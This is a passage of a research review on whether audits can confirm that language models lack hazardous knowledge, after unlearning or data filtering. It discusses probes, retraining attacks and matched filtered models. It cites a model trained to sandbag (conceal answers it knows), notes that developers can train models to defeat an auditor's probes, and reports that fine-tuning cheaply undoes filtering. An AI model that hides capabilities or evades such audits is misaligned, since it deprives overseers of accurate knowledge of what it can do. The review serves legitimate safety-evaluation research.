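PIR learns what recognition normally looks like from questions the model can answer, so it has little opportunity to adapt if unlearning changes how the model represents an answer. A decoder trained on the forget set can learn the new representation, which makes it a tougher test, but it can also learn the facts from its training data. The published results don't separate these two advantages.

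Finally, the papers define erasure differently. Dingeto considers a fact erased if no prompt can bring it back, but Reisizadeh and colleagues would not consider that fact erased if a decoder could recover it from a hidden state.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, apply a third standard: the unlearned model should match one retrained without the facts. They taught invented facts to nine small models and compared many unlearned versions with retrained ones. Some versions matched the retrained model well on the phrasings used in training but gave the facts much higher probability than it did in new phrasings, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17. The standard needs some tolerance, because two models retrained in the same way could differ by up to 0.93 nats on nine facts out of ten.

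### Testing the tests

The best way to judge these probes is to test them on models known to hold or lack a fact. Kaleem (2026) did this in *Compared to What?* with 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. The models were GPT-2 Small and Qwen3 0.6B, both tiny by current standards.

Kaleem taught the models about 108 of the people and chose 48 of those for unlearning. Other copies never learned about the 48 and served as a comparison. In another set of copies, Kaleem froze the lower layers and ran the unlearning only on the upper ones. The lower layers computed exactly the same hidden states as before, so they must still have contained the birthplaces. These copies therefore show what result each test gives when knowledge is hidden.

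Asking the models questions didn't distinguish those that hid the birthplaces from those that had never learned them. Linear probes did, even though Kaleem tested each probe only on people who weren't in the probe's training data. So did the logit lens, which applies the model's own last step to the hidden states of earlier layers, and a version of Deeb and Roger's retraining test that held back half of the forgotten people for testing.

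The table shows how well each measurement separated the Qwen models from a model that was never taught the information. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and higher scores mean more signs of knowledge.

| Measurement | Knowledge hidden by design | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
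| Gain from retraining | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The linear probe detected almost no sign of knowledge after NPO or RMU, which is similar to what Dingeto found. But both models relearned the birthplaces more easily than a model that had never learned them. The same was true of two NPO versions of GPT-2. A linear probe can therefore detect one kind of hidden knowledge well and still miss another.

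RMU's logit-lens score of 0.76 can't reflect birthplaces learned from other questions, because the logit lens involves no training. Kaleem's RMU training also changed only three of the model's 28 blocks, so whatever the earlier blocks had computed about a person's birthplace was still there. This supports the view that RMU can leave knowledge in a model even when linear probes don't detect it, although it doesn't show that the answers recovered from Zephyr came from the model.

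The output probabilities gave another clue, without any need to read hidden states. The unlearned models gave the correct city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. Part of this gap was general damage, since the probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about, but they fell further for the people the models had been made to forget. An auditor might use the gap to detect unlearning. The gap is weaker evidence that the model still knows the right city, because the measurement doesn't show whether the other 11 cities became equally improbable.

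The main weakness of this experiment is its simplicity. Each fact was a single word that the models had learned shortly before unlearning, and freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide knowledge. RMU also barely met Kaleem's limits on damage to the model, and NPO needed a looser limit in most cases.

### Measuring what remains in bits

A probe that works after unlearning may be reading something the original model also contained, or something that unlearning introduced. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to separate the two. Let $Y$ be a label that records whether a text belongs to the forget set, $B$ the hidden state of the original model, and $U$ that of the unlearned model. They divide the information about $Y$ as follows:

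$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only } B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only } U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Unlearning removed the information found only in $B$ and left the information that both models share. The method estimates the shared part by training one linear probe on each model's hidden states and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. The better the probes can predict $Y$ while agreeing, the more information the models share.

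On the TOFU authors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retained 0.41 bits of shared information after unlearning with gradient ascent, 0.26 with NPO and 0.08 with RMU. A model retrained without the authors scored 0.002, which suggests that the wording of the questions doesn't produce the signal. Models with more shared information were also more vulnerable to two attacks that restore forgotten knowledge, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for the retraining attack.

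A linear probe again recovers the least knowledge after unlearning with RMU. Goel and colleagues read only the last layer, so they could have missed knowledge in earlier ones. Their estimate is also a lower bound, so a low score is weaker evidence of removal than they suggest when they propose that a value near zero might certify it.

The audit's probes can score a single question by estimating the probability that it belongs to the forget set. For a question about the writing style of the invented author Xin Lee Williams, that probability fell only from 0.92 to 0.85 after unlearning. For a question about a book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it fell from 0.95 to 0.17. But these scores measure whether a question belongs to the forget set, not whether the model knows the answer. The Williams question might score highly just because it names an author in the forget set, even if the model no longer knew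 anything about her style. For a toxin, the score would be closer to a measure of the model's familiarity with it than of whether the model knows a particular fact about it.

### Training against a probe can reverse it

If hidden states leak information, a developer might train the model until a probe can no longer recover it. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose this remedy in PARS, a method that repeatedly trains decoders on several layers and changes the model to make the decoders fail.

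PARS did better than most alternatives, but much of the knowledge seems to have survived. On TOFU, it lowered the share of correct replies to 13.0%, compared with 18.6% for NPO. After brief retraining on forgotten material, both models scored 20.4%. When the researchers sampled 64 replies to each question, the leakage score was 73.7 for PARS and 84.3 for the original model. With so many attempts, some of those leaks may be lucky guesses.

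*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (May 2026) trained probes to detect from hidden states whether the small model Pythia-70M had memorised a passage. The training data included passages the model could recite, such as software licences, and paraphrases it could not. The researchers tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. Surprisingly, the unlearning methods gradient ascent, NPO and RMU barely affected these probes, even when the methods greatly changed what the model wrote.

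Next, the researchers trained the model to make memorised passages and paraphrases look alike along the probe's direction $\mathbf{w}$. Besides preserving the model's general abilities, the training minimised

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average of } \left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\left[\mathbf{h}_{\text{memorised}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{paraphrase}}\right]\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A new probe trained on the resulting model's last layer then had an accuracy of 0.000 on the passages it hadn't seen. An auditor might take such a low score as proof of erasure. In fact, the probe had sorted every passage perfectly and given each one the wrong label, so reversing its predictions gave an accuracy of 1.000.

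Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that information remains. The paper recommends reporting the larger of $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is the raw accuracy. This corrected score needs its own baseline, because a useless probe tested on seven passages would average 0.656, not 0.5. The reversal was also strong in GPT-2 Medium, where the correction raised the score from 0.061 to 0.939, but slight in Mistral 7B, where it rose from 0.417 to 0.583.

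An untrained copy of Pythia-70M produced part of the memorisation signal, so some of the signal comes from the model's design or the texts. The probe also failed to detect a secret that the researchers had taught the model later, which adds to Deeb and Roger's doubts about tests that rely on facts taught later.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a related change. After unlearning, new probes could still distinguish two kinds of prompt with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99. But in a late layer of the model QwQ, the average reading for one kind changed from +176 to −171 along the direction that had separated the two kinds in the original model. An auditor who reused a probe from before unlearning could therefore get the wrong answer.

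More generally, developers can train a model to defeat the probes they expect an auditor to use.

### How much is one reading worth?

Dingeto's figures for the Gemma model trained to sandbag allow a worked example. PIR picked the right option for 85% of the answers that the model knew and concealed, and for 30% of those it didn't know. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't know a fact about a toxin, and tests it with one multiple-choice question. If PIR picks the right option, the probability that the model knows the fact becomes

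$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.30} \approx 74\%.$$

If PIR picks a wrong option, it becomes

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.70} \approx 18\%.$$

One hit is modest evidence, mainly because PIR also picks the right option for nearly a third of the answers the model doesn't know.

Asking more questions about an entity helps less than it would if the errors were independent, which they rarely are. If a toxin belongs to a well-known family, the model might recognise the right answer to every question from what it knows about the family. The questions may also share wording or an obvious pattern in their wrong options. Each hit multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8, so if the errors were independent, five hits would raise the probability from 50% to 99.5%. If one shared cause decides all five results, five hits provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 74%.

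To combine the results properly, an auditor would need error rates for whole entities, measured on comparable entities that a model is known to have or lack knowledge of. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, take a step toward this with a measure that uses many questions about one subject. They take the hidden state for each question and subtract the hidden state for the same question with the names removed. If the model knows the subject, the differences should point in similar directions. In all ten models they tested, the differences were more consistent for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors.

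The comparison is a little unfair, because the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. After unlearning, the measure was related to how easily attacks could recover the knowledge, but the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. An auditor couldn't yet use the measure to decide whether knowledge of a subject was hidden or erased.

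The rates in the worked example also come from a model trained to withhold answers, and its hidden states still represented those answers in the usual way. Unlearning may change that representation. In Gemma after RMU, PIR picked the right option for 39% of the questions the model had known before, and for 35% of those it had never known. If RMU erased the facts, PIR worked as intended. But if the facts survived in a form that PIR can't read, 39% is now its hit rate for facts the model holds, and a miss would move an auditor from even odds only to

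$$\frac{0.61}{0.61 + 0.65} \approx 48\%.$$

So an auditor who uses the 85% rate to interpret a miss after unlearning assumes that any surviving knowledge is as easy to read as it was before. Kaleem's results for RMU and NPO suggest that this assumption can be wrong.

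## Can absence be confirmed in models that never saw the material?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material, so an auditor has to work out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Developers can avoid this problem by filtering hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. If the filter works, the model lacks the knowledge because it was never trained on the material. The auditor can also examine the filter and the remaining data, as well as the model.

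Filtering can also provide the comparison model that a probe needs. Researchers can train two models in the same way, one with the hazardous documents and one without, and run the same probe on both.

### Training without the hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They first had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% in the final stage. A weaker filter used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to keep in the final stage.

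The researchers found that WMDP's biology questions can often be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, while their unfiltered model scored about 50%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, and their unrelated abilities showed no apparent decline.

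The researchers also trained models on deliberately false texts about biological threats. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false texts should not teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A filtered model that scores above chance may therefore still lack the hazardous facts.

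Anthropic published a similar comparison in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained pairs of models with and without the text they found. With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and scores on prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would give 25%:

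$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. It may have learned from hazardous documents that the filter missed, worked out some answers from ordinary science, or exploited patterns in the questions. The average score is consistent with all three explanations.

One of the six methods searched each document for names on a list of dangerous entities and measured how densely they appeared. Adding this method to the main classifier didn't consistently help, possibly because the classifier already caught most of the same documents. The researchers didn't report what the models knew about any entity on the list.

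### Learning it later, or reading it in the prompt

A filtered model can still learn hazardous material after its original training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on text related to biological threats and found that the filtered ones resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what safeguards added after the original training could withstand.

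An auditor can learn more from a second experiment, in which the models were trained on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. Because the Wikipedia text didn't teach the hazardous facts, any knowledge that returned must already have been in the model.

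Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. A model confirmed to lack a fact about a toxin could therefore still help someone who already has a document containing that fact. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic left both further training and supplied text to future work.

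### What gets past a filter

A filter can explain why a model lacks some knowledge only if the filter caught the relevant documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, at a setting where fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Even a 2% miss rate matters for a single entity. Suppose 50 documents describe a toxin and each has an independent 2% chance of getting through. The probability that at least one does is

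$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

One document that the filter misses might teach the model very little. But misses are unlikely to be independent, since a filter that doesn't include a toxin's second name could let through every document that uses only that name.

A filter's effectiveness is also hard to predict. In Anthropic's study, the classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on all the training data, so the researchers used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

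Hazardous information can also appear in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, so they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

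Token filtering worked much better than document filtering. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models still produced medical words but almost always used them incorrectly, as when one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

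### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another way to deal with missed documents is to let the model learn the hazardous material, but only in a part that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small share of the model's weights for the chosen subject and treats text differently according to its label:

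| Training text | Reserved weights while reading | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the chosen subject | On | Only the reserved weights |
| Labeled as something else | Off | Only the other weights |
| Unlabeled | On | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Labeling mistakes do less harm than with a filter, because once the reserved weights specialise in the subject, even unlabeled text about it mainly changes those weights.

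To measure how much still leaked into the rest of the model, the researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. They confined biology the same way in a larger model trained on Wikipedia. That model took 350 training steps to relearn biology, the same as a strictly filtered model, while a model treated with RMU took 50.

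In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion weights. The method gives each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own removable module. After a module was removed, the model predicted text on that subject about as poorly as one trained on filtered data.

The method did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. In that case, the filtered model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular model matched one that had completed 60%. Much of a model's success on specialist text comes from general knowledge of language, which helps explain why even the lower figure is 60%. Roland and colleagues also caution in a blog post that larger models remain better than smaller ones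 at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that Anthropic hasn't applied the method to its production models.

Both studies judged removal mainly by behaviour: how well the model predicted text on the subject and how quickly it relearned the subject. Shilov and colleagues also measured how strongly each kind of text changed each group of weights. The measurements support their claim that learning went mostly to the intended weights, but don't show which facts remained in the others. Neither study's main experiments used a probe to test for particular facts after the removal.

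*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the level of single entities. It assigns each source of training text its own combination of neurons, so a developer can switch off what the model learned from that source. But if twenty sources described a toxin, the developer would need to find and switch off all twenty, and some of the information could still have reached the neurons that all sources share.

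*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to an already trained model. It trains new removable parts on the hazardous material while training the old parts to work without them, which should make the hazardous knowledge in the old parts decay. The model's attention weights and other shared parts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain. An auditor should treat such a model as one that has gone through unlearning, not as one that never saw the material.

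### Working out what was left out

Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from inferring things from the data that remains. The clearest evidence comes from protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as ordinary language models predict text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is a study of such models led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and at each size compared a model trained on all the data with models trained without viral proteins.

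Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and had almost no effect on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins also grew with model size. On a test of how mutations affect these proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 in the filtered models. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both groups.

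The filtered models therefore gained 36% of the improvement on viral proteins without being trained on any. They presumably applied patterns learned from other proteins, and a larger model can do more of this.

The effect of filtering also varied widely between groups of viruses. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation on viral tests by an average of 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for one viral family, the only one for which the researchers could be confident of any drop, and below 0.02 for two others. An auditor who knew only that the developer had excluded viral proteins and that the average had fallen could be badly wrong about a particular virus.

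Further training on the excluded proteins also undid the safeguard, restoring the lost performance for about $80 in computing time on the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Getting that data may be the main obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. When a model's weights are public, an auditor's finding applies only to the version tested.

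Excluding a single organism may achieve even less. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. When the researchers trained it further on some of these viruses, it also became better at predicting the sequences of a close relative they had held back. The effect was much weaker between more distant groups.

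### Probing models that never saw the data

Wei and colleagues also looked in Evo 2's hidden states for signs of the viruses filtered out of its training data. The model's own outputs barely predicted how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, with a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory results. A linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.159, about the same as a protein model trained without such filtering. Another probe predicted virulence, or how harmful a virus is, with a correlation of 0.46. They conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering, but describe its current abilities as limited and not easy to exploit.

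The researchers' control experiment suggests a less worrying interpretation. They trained the same kinds of probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model that isn't a model of genetic sequences. Evo 2's probes did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence, so Llama's correlations must have been about 0.10 and 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's in both cases.

The probes could also learn from their own training examples. For mutations, there were 5,600 of these, taken from the same experiments as the test examples. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) notes that linear probes often find biologically meaningful signals in models of genetic sequences. The probes may have combined such general signals with what they learned about viruses from the examples. To find out how much Evo 2 itself knew about the excluded viruses, the researchers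 would have needed a version of Evo 2 trained on them.

Maiwald and colleagues had matched models, trained with and without viral proteins. They trained probes on the models' attention patterns to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Excluding viral proteins from the models' training data lowered the probes' precision on those proteins by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model and by 1.6 to 1.7 points in the two middle sizes. An auditor would struggle to notice such a small difference without an unfiltered model for comparison.

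Rathi and Radford ran the matched test most relevant to an auditor of language models. They trained a linear probe on each model to distinguish medical from non-medical tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Yet the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. An auditor who took the probe's success as a sign of medical knowledge would have greatly overestimated what these models knew.

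The filtered models did much worse when the probe had to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models mainly separate the kinds of text they were trained on from the kinds they weren't. That distinction is enough to identify medical text, but not to tell one branch of medicine from another. If the same is true of hazardous subjects, a probe for "toxins" could work well on a model that has learned nothing about any toxin.

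Refusals can be misleading for the same reason. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and those that had never seen medical tokens learned to refuse at twice the rate of the unfiltered model. A model that refuses to discuss a toxin may therefore have no knowledge of it.

None of these studies tested an SAE feature, or a probe for facts about one dangerous entity, on matched filtered and unfiltered models, and nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is Kaleem's experiment with tiny models and the birthplaces of invented people. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could study what ignorance looks like inside a model, which they say has received little research.

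Such a test would still be limited because a filter removes a whole subject, so the two models would differ in much more than their knowledge of one toxin. A probe might give a negative result on the filtered model because that model is poor at toxicology in general, yet give a false positive on a model that knows toxicology well but has never encountered that toxin. Training a second copy of a leading model just for comparison would also be extremely expensive, so an auditor would probably have to rely on error rates measured in much smaller models.
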